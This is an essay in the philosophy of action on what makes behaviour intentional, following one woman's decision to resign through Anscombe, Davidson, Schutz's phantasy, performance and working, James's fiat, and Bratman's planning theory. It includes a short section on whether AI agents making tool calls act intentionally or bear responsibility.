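# Intention, covert deliberation and overt bodily action: when does behaviour count as an intentional performance?

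## What an intention is and what the question asks

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. If a man catches his foot on a rug and trips, something has happened to him, but if he trips on purpose to get a laugh, he has done something. Most philosophers who work on this difference explain it by appeal to intention. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers he published from 1963 onwards, set the terms of the debate.

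On Monday, a woman on the train daydreams about resigning from her job and pictures her manager's face. On Tuesday she starts seriously weighing the salary against the hours. By Wednesday evening she has decided to resign. On Thursday she drafts the whole letter in her head while walking home, and on Friday morning she types it and clicks "send".

At which point has she done something? Friday's click plainly counts, while Monday's daydream counts only in the loose sense in which people "do" whatever passes through their minds. The days between are harder to classify. Nobody at the office could have seen her decide, yet Davidson was ready to treat deciding as an act, and he stretched the phrase "bodily movement" to cover mental acts like deciding and computing. Thursday's drafting looks like work because it takes effort and can go well or badly, but it may be only preparation. The Stanford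 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates that distinction with baking: someone who buys flour and eggs is preparing to bake, and has begun once they turn on the oven the following week. Ordinary English blurs the distinction, since on Wednesday night the woman can already say "I'm resigning on Friday", in the present tense, before she has taken any outward step. Alfred Schutz, an Austrian-born philosopher of the social sciences, called the daydream phantasy, what she means to carry through performance, and the part she does with her body working.

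If she had meant only to save the draft and had clicked the wrong button, her finger would have moved in much the same way and the manager would have received the same letter. But she would not have sent it intentionally. So neither the movement nor its result, taken alone, shows what made Friday's act intentional.

### Three uses of one word

Anscombe began her book by observing that people speak of intention in three kinds of statement, and all three fit the woman. On Wednesday night she intends to resign, though nothing has happened yet. On Friday she types the letter with the intention of resigning, and she sends it intentionally rather than by accident.

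Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" has three separate meanings, in the way that "bank" has two. She argued that if we are tempted to split a plainly unambiguous word into several senses, the temptation shows how poorly we understand the concept. Philosophers of action have mostly agreed with her that the task is to find what unites the three uses, but they have disagreed about which use to start from.

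Davidson's change of mind shows why the choice matters. In 1963 he started from the intention with which someone acts, and he thought this phrase did not refer to any state or event in the person. To mention the woman's intention in typing was just to redescribe her typing in light of what she wanted and believed. Acting intentionally was then acting with some such intention. He expected intending to do something later to be simple to explain, but it turned out to be the hardest of the three. A person may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it, and may never start building. That person intends something even though there is no act to redescribe. Davidson came to regard this bare intending as the basic notion, and he found it in ordinary action as well. He pointed out that while someone is writing the first letter of a word, their attitude to the rest of the word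 is hard to distinguish from their attitude just before they started writing.

Anscombe connected the three uses through a question. Intentional actions, on her account, are those to which "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can refuse the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that". Melamed, in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention* (2020), explains how a short exchange can involve all three uses. Someone who asks the woman why she is typing assumes that she is typing intentionally. Her reply, "I'm resigning," expresses an intention. Together, the question and answer give the intention with which she types. This shows how the uses depend on one another in conversation, but it doesn't settle what an intention is, and in particular whether it is a mental state that helps to cause the act, as Davidson and most philosophers after him have held.

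### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers also use the technical term "intentionality", which is easily confused with "intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the underlying idea is that a mind is aimed at an object as a bow is aimed at a target. The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the term into modern use in 1874.

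Monday's daydream has intentionality in this sense, because it is about resigning. So does her husband's fear that she will do it. Neither of them yet intends anything. An intention must also be about something, since nobody can intend without intending something. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists intentions as only one of many kinds of state with this feature, alongside beliefs, hopes and desires. Showing that a state is about resigning therefore doesn't show that anyone intends to resign.

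Things without minds can also be about something. The letter is about her resignation because people write and read English. Keshet, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), calls this derived intentionality and illustrates it with a thermometer that displays 22°C. The display is about the temperature only because people built it and read it that way. If the figure is wrong, the device has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken. Keshet calls the aboutness of such a thought intrinsic, since the thought has its meaning for the thinker regardless of who else interprets it.

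### Direction of fit

Intentions differ from beliefs in what should change when they don't match the facts. Suppose that on Wednesday the woman believes her notice period is one month, but her contract sets it at three. She ought to change the belief. Now suppose that Friday passes and she has not resigned, although she never changed her mind. The failure is then in what she did, and nothing was false.

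Philosophers call this contrast "direction of fit", and they usually explain it with a story of Anscombe's, in which an intention is like a shopping list and a belief is like a detective's record. A man goes round a shop with his list, and the detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The list and the record may end up identical. But if the man comes home with margarine where his list has butter, then, in Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". If the detective has written "butter" for margarine, the mistake is in the record, and he can correct it by changing what he wrote.

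John Searle, an American philosopher, held that desires have the same direction of fit as intentions. As Kissine (2007) reports his view, when a belief fails to fit the world, the fault lies with the believer, but when a desire or an intention goes unfulfilled, the fault lies, from the person's point of view, with the world. Direction of fit therefore distinguishes intending to resign from believing that one will, but it doesn't distinguish intending to resign from merely wanting to, which the woman may have done for years.

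Some philosophers doubt that the direction-of-fit metaphor can define anything. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001), Sobel and Copp examine the philosopher Michael Smith's attempt to spell it out. On Smith's formula, a belief tends to disappear when its owner has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to persist and to dispose its owner to change things. Sobel and Copp reply that an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot, dry road goes on believing that the road is dry. One could repair the formula by requiring that the driver accept what the perception shows, but accepting it means believing it, which makes the definition of belief circular. Some desires don't fit the formula either. A fair-weather fan stops wanting the team to win once it starts losing.

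Anscombe seems to have had in mind a norm about what counts as the mistake, not a tendency in how people respond to it. Sobel and Copp think this version is circular too, because it assumes we already understand the difference between a state that can be true and one that can only be satisfied. Their objections count against using direction of fit to define belief and desire, but it still seems to describe correctly where the error lies on Friday evening.

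### One act, several descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a burglar outside that he is at home. Davidson held that he has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. He meant to flip the switch and light the room, but not to alert anybody.

In the example, "Because I wanted to turn on the light" explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the burglar, even though the two are, on Davidson's view, the same event. A reason therefore explains an act only as described in a certain way, and an act is intentional only under some of its descriptions. Hamlet, for example, intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though the man is Polonius.

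Davidson drew from this a test for whether something is a person's act: it is if it is intentional under at least one description. A man who tips out his cup on purpose spills the coffee intentionally. If he believes the cup holds tea, he spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still his act because he meant to tip out the cup. If somebody jogs his elbow, the spilling is not his act, though people may still say that he spilled the coffee. Alvin Goldman counted acts differently, treating alerting the burglar as a further act generated by flipping the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that both sides agree on the more important point that unintentional acts depend on intentional ones.

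When the woman clicks "send", she also forfeits a bonus due the following week. She had forgotten about the bonus, so she does not forfeit it intentionally. But suppose she also knows that an overworked colleague will have to take on her clients. She does not want this, and it is not part of her plan. Does she burden him intentionally?

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Anscombe imagined a man at a pump who knows that the water he is sending to a house is poisoned and who answers, when asked, that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By her test, that answer means he does not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention concludes that, in a nearly identical case, the man does poison the household intentionally, although he does not intend to. Distinguishing the descriptions of an action resolves cases where nobody foresaw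 the effect, but when the effect was foreseen it only shows where philosophers disagree.

### Language models, AI agents and tool calls

The same questions now come up about software. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. A selection rule, often partly random, picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then commonly train it further on scored samples of its own output.

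An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through software or machines. Chai and Railton, in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), observe that for now people set most of the goals, while the system forms the sub-goals and plans. Tool calls connect the model's text to the world. According to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It outputs a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

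Suppose the woman tells an AI agent to resign for her. The model outputs a request containing the manager's address and the text of a letter, and a mail program sends it. Has the AI agent done anything? Keshet would say it has not, in any sense that matters for responsibility. On this argument, random selection among likely tokens makes the output less predictable, but it doesn't mean that anyone chooses or endorses the result. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including planning, learning and independence from outside control, and they see little reason to deny that even a robot vacuum cleaner has some modest agency. The fact that a separate program sends the letter cannot settle the question by itself, because when the woman sends a letter herself, she too only moves a finger and machines deliver it.

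Even if a model's words are about the world, that does not settle whether it acts intentionally either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and outside facts. The overview replies that this argument, if correct, still does not show whether the model does so intentionally. It finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them.

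### Goal-directed, intentional, responsible

Much of this dispute depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. Is the behaviour goal-directed, meaning that it adjusts to reach a certain outcome? Is it intentional? Is whoever or whatever produced it responsible for it, a proper target of praise or blame?

Behaviour can have a goal without clearly being intentional. A cat stalking a bird acts in a way that a fire burning a log does not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes, but a long tradition reserves intentional action for human acts such as phoning a friend or knitting a sweater. Chai and Railton consider a simpler organism, the larva of a sponge, which has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. Pacherie, in *Agency* (2026), warns that philosophers who start from human intentional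 action find it difficult to give a positive account of such simpler cases. We must leave open at the outset whether any of this behaviour requires intentions, so that our definition does not settle the question in advance.

Whether someone is responsible for an act is a separate question from whether they did it intentionally. If the woman forgets to hand over a file and a client loses money, the firm may fairly blame her even though she did not do it intentionally. The man at the pump is responsible for a great deal however philosophers classify the poisoning. A four-year-old who hides the car keys does it on purpose, but few parents would hold the child responsible as they would an adult.

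Keshet connects the questions by arguing that responsibility requires an agent who undertakes commitments and can answer for them. This requires states that mean something to the agent and a capacity to take actions as one's own. A person meets none of these conditions during an epileptic seizure. In Keshet's view, a language model never meets them, and responsibility for its outputs stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it. Someone could accept this view of responsibility and still hold that the AI agent's behaviour was directed at getting the letter sent.

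## Schutz's distinction between phantasy, performance and working

Alfred Schutz came to his distinctions through sociology. Max Weber, one of its founders, had defined action as conduct guided by meaning, but Schutz thought Weber had never made clear what meaning was. He looked for an answer in phenomenology, the school of philosophy Edmund Husserl founded, which describes experience as it appears to the person who has it. Husserl called Schutz "a banker by day and a philosopher by night", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*. Schutz's main book, *The Phenomenology of the Social World*, appeared in German in 1932. He moved to the United States in 1939, after Hitler had annexed Austria.

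Schutz (1945), in *On Multiple Realities*, wanted to describe the everyday world as the place where people act, and he complained that philosophers had no agreed vocabulary for the different ways of being active. People do not experience everything they spontaneously do as an action, and they do not experience every action as changing something outside them. His own classification takes up about a page. It can be laid out as a series of questions:

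| Question | If not | If so |
|---|---|---|
| Does the experience have meaning for the person? | A reflex or something similar, such as a knee jerk | Conduct |
| Did the person project it in advance? | Mere conduct, such as a habit | Action |
| If it is covert, does the person intend to carry it through? | Phantasy, such as a daydream | Performance, such as solving a problem in the head |
| Does it enter the outer world by bodily movement? | Covert performance | Working, such as speaking chosen words |

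### The actor's point of view

Behaviourists, the psychologists who confined themselves to observable behaviour, already distinguished overt from covert behaviour, and some added a "subovert" kind for speech. Schutz found these terms useless for his purpose because he wanted to know what a person makes of his own activity. An observer can describe that activity in terms of stimulus and response, but the person does not experience it that way. Behaviour that looks the same to an observer may mean different things to the people doing it, or nothing at all. For example, someone whose head drops forward at an auction may be bidding or falling asleep.

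One objection is that nobody else can check what an activity means to the person doing it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel criticized Weber's method on similar grounds, because he thought it relied on introspection that no one could verify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schutz agreed that social scientists must test their claims, and that Weber would have been wrong if he had relied on empathy with hidden states. But he thought Nagel had adopted Descartes's division between an observable body and an unobservable mind, and had prescribed methods for studying social life before asking what social life is.

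Schutz's questions are about the actor's experience, but the actor can also answer them wrongly, and Schutz's account helps to explain why. People absorbed in acting attend to what they are trying to bring about, and they can examine their activity only by stopping to look back on it. They may then remember it as tidier than it was. One of Schutz's favourite examples, taken from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, was of someone who remembers choosing between two clear options when they had in fact wavered among several that kept changing.

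### From reflex to action

Schutz used "meaning" in an unusual sense. He thought people give meaning to an experience by looking back on it and picking it out from the flow of their other experiences. An experience is therefore meaningful only if the person can recall it afterwards and ask how it came about. He thought this excluded the knee jerk, the narrowing of the pupil, blinking and blushing. It also excluded a person's gait, facial expressions and the features of handwriting that interest graphologists. He wrote that people live through all these experiences without keeping any trace of them in memory.

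Taken literally, Schutz's memory test looks wrong, because patients remember the doctor tapping their knee and their leg kicking, and many people remember a blush for years. Schutz could answer that they remember something that happened to their bodies, not something they did. But he would then be excluding the knee jerk from conduct because the patient didn't do it, and no longer on the basis of memory. The classification can survive this change, but it then depends on what counts as doing something, which Schutz has not explained.

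Schutz preferred the word "conduct" to "behaviour" because people also use "behaviour" for reflexes. Conduct need not involve intent, and it includes what people do more or less automatically from habit, tradition or emotion. If a man locks his front door every morning without thinking, Schutz would call this conduct, and it would be action only if the man had devised it beforehand. Schutz's "action" is therefore narrower than intentional action as Anscombe understood it. The man has not planned to lock the door, but if asked why he is doing it, he can say that he wants to keep burglars out. Schutz might reply that locking up belongs to a larger project, such as leaving for work, which the man did have in mind. That reply would cover some habits, but probably not one like stroking one's beard.

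When a woman talks to a friend face to face, the friend works out what she thinks from her words, tone, expression and gestures. On Schutz's account, the speaker has normally projected only the conveying of a thought in suitable words. Uttering the words is therefore working, while her tone and gestures are at best conduct, and some may be reflexes. Schutz wrote that this holds "under normal circumstances", which leaves room for exceptions. A barrister who practises a gesture in front of the mirror has projected it, so making it in court is working, even if it would look just like anyone else's gesture on film.

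The speaker's friend is performing but not working. She is trying to understand the speaker's thought as a whole, and she carries this out without needing to change anything in the outer world. Schutz placed scientific theorising in the same class. A scientist thinking through a problem has a project and intends to reach a solution, which distinguishes theorising from daydreaming. Taking the measurements on which the theory rests and writing the paper are both working, but Schutz did not count either as part of theorising.

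### What will have been done

According to Schutz, to project an action is to imagine it as already completed. He accepted the American philosopher John Dewey's view that people rehearse future actions in imagination, and added that they imagine the act in the future perfect tense, as one they "will have" performed. On Wednesday evening, the woman who is going to resign thinks of the letter as something she will have sent by the weekend. She needs to have that result in mind before she can work out the steps that lead to it, such as finding the right address and writing the text.

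Schutz distinguished acting in progress from the finished act. While typing, the woman has her mind on her resignation rather than on the typing. If she pauses to reflect, she can review only the part she has already done. Only the project lets her view the whole act before she finishes it. But this view has gaps, and Schutz called such anticipations "empty". She has imagined the letter as sent, but not the telephone ringing while she types it. What happens may or may not fulfil what she anticipated, so Schutz held that only the finished act can turn out to be a success or a failure.

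The project also fixes where one action ends and another begins. Someone watching a woodcutter could count each blow of the axe, the felling of the tree or the whole morning's work as one action. The movements alone don't determine which count is right. In a passage from the 1932 book, reproduced in the Mises Institute's *What You Always Wanted to Know about Alfred Schutz*, Schutz complained that sociologists arbitrarily pick out a segment and treat it as the fact to be explained. He recommended asking the man what he is doing, which reveals that he is working for a lumber company. According to the column, the passage provides an argument against reducing actions to physical causes, because anyone who attempts the reduction must first identify the actions, and cannot do so without mentioning what people are trying to achieve.

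The woodcutter is working for a company, but he is also felling this particular tree and earning his rent. Schutz accepted that projects nest in this way. Froman (2001) explains in *The Question of "Equilibrium" in Human Action* that, for Schutz, any end serves as a means to some further end, and the series leads up to what Schutz called the person's life-plan. The number of actions the woodcutter performs therefore depends on which project we are asking about. A single blow is not normally an action by itself, but it would be if he had planned it separately, as he might plan the last stroke that decides which way the tree falls.

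Davidson's light-switch example is about one event with several descriptions. Schutz asked how a long series of movements can be one action, and answered that it is one when the person has imagined a single result for it.

Schutz called this imagined result the person's "in-order-to motive". The woman types in order to resign. He distinguished it from her "because motives", the past events that led her to form the project, such as a humiliating meeting in the spring. She can discover those only by looking back on her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that observers who overlook this difference in time often mistake the outcome of an act for its motive. A colleague who learned that the woman had forfeited her bonus might conclude that she wanted to make a point about money, even though she had never thought about the bonus.

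### The absent fiat

People imagine things both when they plan and when they daydream. Schutz held that imagining by itself always lacks what he called the "fiat" (Latin for "let it be done"), the resolve to make the imagined thing real. He concentrated on showing where this resolve is missing and wrote little about what it consists of, a question other philosophers have examined more closely.

A daydream that includes a decision seems to be a counterexample. On Monday's train the woman may imagine weighing things up, deciding to resign and marching into the manager's office. Schutz replied by separating the act of imagining from what the person imagines. A person can imagine an action complete with motives, a choice between alternatives, a place in a larger plan and even an intention to carry it through. But all of this belongs to the imagined scene, and Schutz, borrowing an expression from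 Husserl, said that such terms carry quotation marks. The woman on the train has only imagined resolving to resign.

Someone who is imagining does not meet the resistance that the world offers to action, and can decide at will what happens next. Schutz compared this freedom to a condition in Roman law that one party can choose whether to fulfil. The freedom has limits. People can imagine a winged horse or a perpetual-motion machine, but not a regular solid with ten faces, which is logically impossible. They can speed up or slow down imagined events, but they keep growing older while they do it.

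Dreamers have less freedom than daydreamers. They may be unable to change the course of a nightmare, for example. Schutz thought that the resolves people seem to make in dreams are remnants of resolves they made while awake. The dreamed self often does its work without a fiat, and with far too much or too little effort for the result. He concluded that a sleeping person does not act.

Schutz is less sure whether daydreaming counts as action. In the definitions near the start of the paper, he treats a daydream as a kind of action, describing it as a projected covert action that lacks an intention. Later he declines to settle whether imagining is ever action, and warns that "project" does not mean quite the same thing when applied to imagining. One can plan to spend a train journey daydreaming, but one is then planning to imagine, and still doesn't intend to bring about the imagined events.

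This raises a difficulty that Schutz seems not to have noticed. A novelist might set aside a morning to imagine a quarrel between two characters, and then do it. She had a project, intended to carry it through, and succeeded. Her imagining seems to fit Schutz's definition of a covert performance, yet he says flatly that the imagining self neither works nor performs. We can keep his definitions by treating the imagining as a performance and the quarrel itself as phantasy. That is in the spirit of his own distinction between imagining and what is imagined, but he would have to give up his claim that the imagining self does not perform.

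### Don Quixote and the windmills

Cervantes's Don Quixote takes some windmills for giants and charges at them. Schutz raised the case as an objection to his own claim that imagining never changes the outer world, since the charge is a bodily event in that world. Don Quixote also has an in-order-to motive, to kill the giants, and a because motive, his duty as a knight to fight wicked giants wherever he meets them. The charge fits his plan for his whole life.

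Schutz held that Don Quixote is working, not phantasizing, when he charges the windmills. Don Quixote believes the giants are real things in the everyday world. He has misidentified what is in front of him, as someone might mistake a distant man for a tree until they come closer. His charge counts as working because he has projected the attack, intends to carry it through, and does so with his body. In Davidson's terms, he intentionally attacks the thing ahead of him but doesn't intentionally attack a windmill, just as Hamlet doesn't intentionally kill Polonius.

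On Schutz's reading, Don Quixote moves into phantasy only after he crashes into the windmill. He admits that it is a windmill now, but not that it was one all along, as most people in his position would. He explains that his enemy the magician transformed the giants at the last moment to vex him. With this explanation he stops treating the world of working as the real one and starts treating his imagined world, in which giants and magicians fit together, as real instead. Schutz called such a world a "finite province of meaning", a set of experiences that share a style, are compatible with one another, and can seem real to someone absorbed in them. Dreams, stage plays and scientific theory are other provinces. People pass from one to another in a leap that feels like a kind of shock, for instance when they fall asleep or when the curtain goes up in a theatre.

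Schutz's account of the charge is convincing, but his account of the magician uses a second idea of phantasy. The daydreamer on the train imagines resigning without intending to do it, but Don Quixote believes the magician is real. If he rode off to punish the magician, he would have a project and an intention and would be moving his body, so he would meet all of Schutz's criteria for working. Which world a person takes to be real is therefore separate from whether they intend to carry out what they imagine, and only the intention decides whether they are performing.

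### What makes a project practicable

Schutz returned to the difference between projecting and phantasizing in *Choosing among projects of action* (1951), but the essay dates from around the time of "On Multiple Realities". Lester Embree, who edited the essay's unpublished sections as Schutz's *Choice and the Social Sciences* (2011), describes a typescript dated September 1945, three months after "On Multiple Realities" appeared.

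The new condition was that a project must be practicable. The sociologist Hubert Knoblauch quotes the central passage in Barber and Dreher's *The Interrelation of Phenomenology, Social Sciences and the Arts* (2014). Someone projecting an action may consider only ends and means they believe are within their reach. They may not invent changes in circumstances they cannot control, and they must weigh the chances and risks by what they know of similar cases. The action must be of a type that, as far as they know, would have been feasible if they had tried it in the past. In Schutz's grammatical terms, pure phantasy is in the optative mood, which expresses wishes, whereas a project is in the potential mood, which expresses what someone could do. The woman can enjoy imagining that the entire office walks out with her, but she cannot project it unless she believes she could bring it about.

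According to Froman, Schutz held that practicability depends on two things. The first is the world as taken for granted, which is everything a person accepts without question until something casts doubt on it, and supposes that others accept too. The woman, for example, assumes that email arrives and that employees are allowed to leave. The second is what Schutz called the person's biographically determined situation, which includes their place in society, what they can and can't control, and the interests that determine which facts matter to them. The woman's savings and length of service are part of this situation.

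Most of what people take for granted is indefinite. They assume that the far side of an object has some colour, but normally leave open which one. Husserl called such cases open possibilities. If the colour starts to matter, definite alternatives begin to compete, and he called these problematic possibilities. Schutz thought that choosing between projects differs from choosing between two things on a table. The things both exist beforehand, but a person has to create the alternative projects one after another, and the person's situation changes a little while they go back and forth. According to Froman, this is why Schutz denied that anyone begins deliberating from a state of balance. The woman did not have two equally weighted options before she started to wonder about her job.

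Practicability depends on what the person believes, so it fits Schutz's treatment of Don Quixote, who has no doubt that a lance can kill a giant. The fit is imperfect because the world as taken for granted is supposed to be one that others take for granted too, and Sancho Panza can see that the giants are windmills. Schutz would probably say that Don Quixote wrongly assumes others see the world as he does.

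Practicability separates projects from idle wishes, but it cannot replace the fiat, by which a person resolves on one of those projects. Monday's daydream of resigning is practicable, since anybody with a job can resign, but it remains a phantasy because the woman doesn't yet mean to do it. Checking on Tuesday that she could afford to resign doesn't by itself mean that she intends to.

### Is every overt action a performance?

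In the 1945 paper, Schutz asks about the intention to carry a project through only when the action is covert. He considers the question unnecessary for overt actions because "any overt action is a performance". Acting on a stage, pretending and doodling all look like counterexamples, since people doing these things move their bodies without seeming to mean what they do.

An actor playing Hamlet thrusts his sword through a curtain. He has rehearsed the movement, so it is a projected overt action, but he does not intend to kill anyone. Schutz can reply that the actor's project was to show an audience how Hamlet kills Polonius, not to kill Polonius, and that he intends to carry out that project. He is therefore working, and the killing is a killing only in quotation marks, like the decision in the daydream. The same reply covers a man who pretends to be asleep so that his children will leave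 him in peace. He intends them to think he is asleep, though he does not intend to sleep.

Children's make-believe is more awkward, because Schutz lists it among the worlds of phantasy. Two children pouring imaginary tea have to pass real cups and talk to each other, and Schutz insists elsewhere in the paper that all communication depends on working. Knoblauch observes that it is hard to see how imagining could be cut off from everyday life when people share it by communicating. The best description available to Schutz is that the children are working when they move the cups and talk, and phantasizing about the tea.

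Doodling is usually conduct and not action, because the doodler has no project. The claim about overt actions therefore does not apply to a man who draws spirals during a telephone call. If he notices halfway through that the spirals look like a sheep and decides to add legs, he has a project from then on.

The claim holds in all these cases, but partly because of how Schutz defines his terms. Whenever a movement appears to lack a purpose, we can find another project that the person did intend to carry out, or say that there was no project and call it conduct. The drawback is clear if, on Tuesday, the woman types out a full letter of resignation to see how it would feel, with no intention of sending it. She is performing the project of writing a letter, but she is still only phantasizing about resigning. It is correct to call her typing an overt action and therefore a performance, but that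 leaves out whether she is resigning, which is what her husband would want to know. It makes sense to ask whether something is a performance only in relation to a particular project, and an overt action may be mere phantasy in relation to some projects.

### Imagination inside and outside action

Knoblauch objects more generally that Schutz's account of imagination is blatantly contradictory. In the 1932 book, Schutz says that all projecting is a phantasying of action, and in a later essay he says that to project an act I must place myself "in my fantasy" at a time when I have already accomplished it. Imagination is thus part of every action. But in "On Multiple Realities", Schutz puts imagination in a province of its own, which people can enter and leave only by a leap, and denies that the imagining self performs anything.

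Schutz saw the difficulty but answered it only briefly, in a footnote. He suggested that one province can contain "enclaves" of another, and that projecting is an enclave of phantasy inside the world of working. Knoblauch finds this unsatisfying because people make projects all the time in everyday life. The enclave would have to run through the whole everyday world, and it would then be hard to maintain that the two provinces were separate. Knoblauch treats the contrast between the optative and the potential as another attempt at a solution, since it turns the sharp boundary into a matter of degree. But he thinks it overstates the importance of control, because in a society with an elaborate division of labour, people carry out most of their projects with the help of organisations and technologies they don't control.

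Knoblauch also complains that Schutz leaves no room for anything new. Schutz wrote that people base their projects on earlier acts of a similar type. If a project is only a past action moved into the future, it is unclear how anyone could project something that has not been done before. Knoblauch's solution is to give imagination a larger role in action. A climber who knows a mountain only in dry weather and wants to climb it in the rain has to combine his memories of the mountain with his memories of rain elsewhere. Knoblauch also draws on the sociologist Hans Joas, who holds that people cope with situations creatively and adapt their goals as they go instead of merely carrying out a plan. On this view, a daydream is the imagining that belongs to ordinary action, taken by itself.

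Joas's point is a stronger objection to a rigid reading of the future-perfect project than to Schutz's considered view. Schutz allowed that people can modify what they are doing as they do it, and he saw the project as full of gaps that only the action can fill. In the 1951 essay, he also conceded that a new project's ends, means and situation need only resemble earlier ones in type. This leaves room for novelty in the details but does not explain where a new type of action would come from.

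The charge of contradiction seriously damages the theory of provinces, but it does less damage to the classification. To tell phantasy from performance, we need only ask whether a person intends to carry out what they imagine. Both can involve imagination, which doesn't have to belong to a separate world in either case. We can also describe the woman's week more naturally without the separate world. On Monday she imagines handing in her notice and pictures her manager's face, and on Tuesday she may picture the same face while she works out whether she can afford to leave. Schutz's theory of provinces would require a leap between the two, marked by a shock, but she may well have noticed neither.

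## What turns an imagined course of action into an intention

Schutz almost certainly took the word "fiat" from William James, the American psychologist and philosopher whose theory of reality he discusses at the start of "On Multiple Realities". James examined this resolve in much more detail than Schutz did.

### James's fiat

According to James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), two things have to be in a person's mind just before a voluntary movement. The first is an image of what the movement will feel like or bring about, and this determines which movement the person makes. A man about to write "Peter", for example, thinks of different letters and sounds from a man about to write "Paul". The second is the fiat, the consent or resolve that the act shall happen. James thought that the fiat was the essence of voluntary action and that it was the same for every act, whether a person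 was moving the left arm or the right.

He then argued that most voluntary acts don't need a fiat. During a conversation he would notice a pin on the floor and pick it up without resolving to, or find himself eating raisins long after he had finished dinner. In his view, the idea of a movement produces the movement unless another idea blocks it. He invited readers to imagine crooking a finger while keeping it straight. He reported that the finger tingles but stays still because the thought of its not moving is also present.

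James's favourite example was getting out of bed on a freezing morning. People may lie there for an hour telling themselves to get up. James found that he usually got up without deciding to. He would forget both the warmth and the cold for a moment, think of something he had to do that day, and discover that he was already on his feet.

This reverses Schutz's order of explanation. For Schutz, a project stays a phantasy until the person adds a fiat. For James, the idea of acting leads to action unless something prevents it, so he has to explain why the woman daydreaming about her resignation on Monday's train does nothing about it. He would say that other thoughts hold her back, such as the thought of her rent, or simply of being on a train. She needs an express fiat only if she has to overcome such thoughts. James held that this takes an effort of attention, in which the person keeps the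 unwelcome idea in mind until it displaces the others. A drunkard can always find another description for the next drink, for example that it would be a sin to waste it. James thought the drunkard could save himself if he managed to keep thinking of taking the drink as being a drunkard.

But James saw that attention could not fully explain consent, because people often consent to something while still thinking of the reasons against it. He compared consent to belief. When we believe, we say that something is so, and when we consent, we say "let it be" so. He took the analysis no further because he thought it futile to explain either attitude in simpler terms.

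James's account also fits decisions to act now better than decisions to act later. He held that only movements of our own bodies follow directly from willing. But when the woman decides on Wednesday evening to resign on Friday, no movement directly follows, and none should. James noticed that resolute people treat a decision as settled, while irresolute people treat every decision as provisional, but he attributed this to character. A century later, philosophers made treating a decision as settled central to what an intention is.

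### Desire, belief and judgement

One way to avoid an unanalysable fiat is to construct intention from more familiar states. The woman wants to get away from her manager and believes that resigning would achieve this. In his 1963 account, Davidson appealed only to a desire and a belief of this kind, which he also took to cause the act. But she had both on Monday and may have had them for years. Requiring a stronger desire doesn't help, because on Tuesday she may already want to leave more than she wants to stay and still be weighing it up.

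Davidson later changed his mind and took bare intending as basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified it in 1978 with an "all-out" judgement that the action is desirable. On Tuesday the woman makes only conditional judgements, that leaving would be better considering the hours and that staying would be better considering the salary. On Wednesday she judges without qualification that leaving is better. Davidson added that people cannot intend what they believe to be impossible.

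The American philosopher Michael Bratman objected that people can choose between options even when they know neither is better. Suppose it makes no difference whether the woman resigns on Friday morning or Friday afternoon. She can still decide on the morning, but she couldn't intend to resign then if intending required judging the morning better. Davidson could require only that she judge the morning no worse. But she would then meet the condition for intending to resign at both times, even though she knows she can resign only once.

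Weakness of will raises a different problem. A smoker may conclude that he ought to quit and then decide to carry on. Davidson replied that the smoker has made only a conditional judgement that quitting is better in light of everything he has considered, while his all-out judgement favours smoking. Few philosophers have accepted this. It seems possible for the smoker to judge without qualification that quitting is better and still not intend to quit. The woman could be in a similar position on Tuesday night if she has no doubt that she should resign but puts off deciding. So judging that an action is best doesn't seem to be the same as intending to do it.

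### Plans and what they demand

Bratman thought Davidson had overlooked what intentions do between the time people form them and the time they act on them. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions are plans and are usually incomplete. On Wednesday evening the woman has decided to resign on Friday, but she has not decided what the letter will say. Her decision still changes how she thinks about the next two days.

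An imagined course of action becomes an intention when the person settles the question of whether to do it. Suppose that on Tuesday an employee is considering resigning, among other possibilities. By Thursday she takes it for granted that she is leaving and thinks about how to do it. If a friend asks whether she will be at the company's spring conference, she can say no.

She also resists reopening the question. On Thursday her manager is unusually pleasant. If she merely preferred to leave, liking him more might be enough to make her reconsider. Because she has decided, she won't reconsider unless something important happens, such as the offer of a transfer to another department.

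Her intention to resign requires her to find a means of doing so. She believes that she cannot resign without giving written notice, so she would be irrational if she neither intended to write a letter nor gave up the idea of resigning.

Finally, her intention rules out conflicting plans. On Thursday afternoon a colleague asks her to lead a six-month project. She might enjoy it, and on Tuesday she could have counted it as a reason to stay. But she knows she cannot both lead the project and leave, so she turns it down without having to work out how good the offer is.

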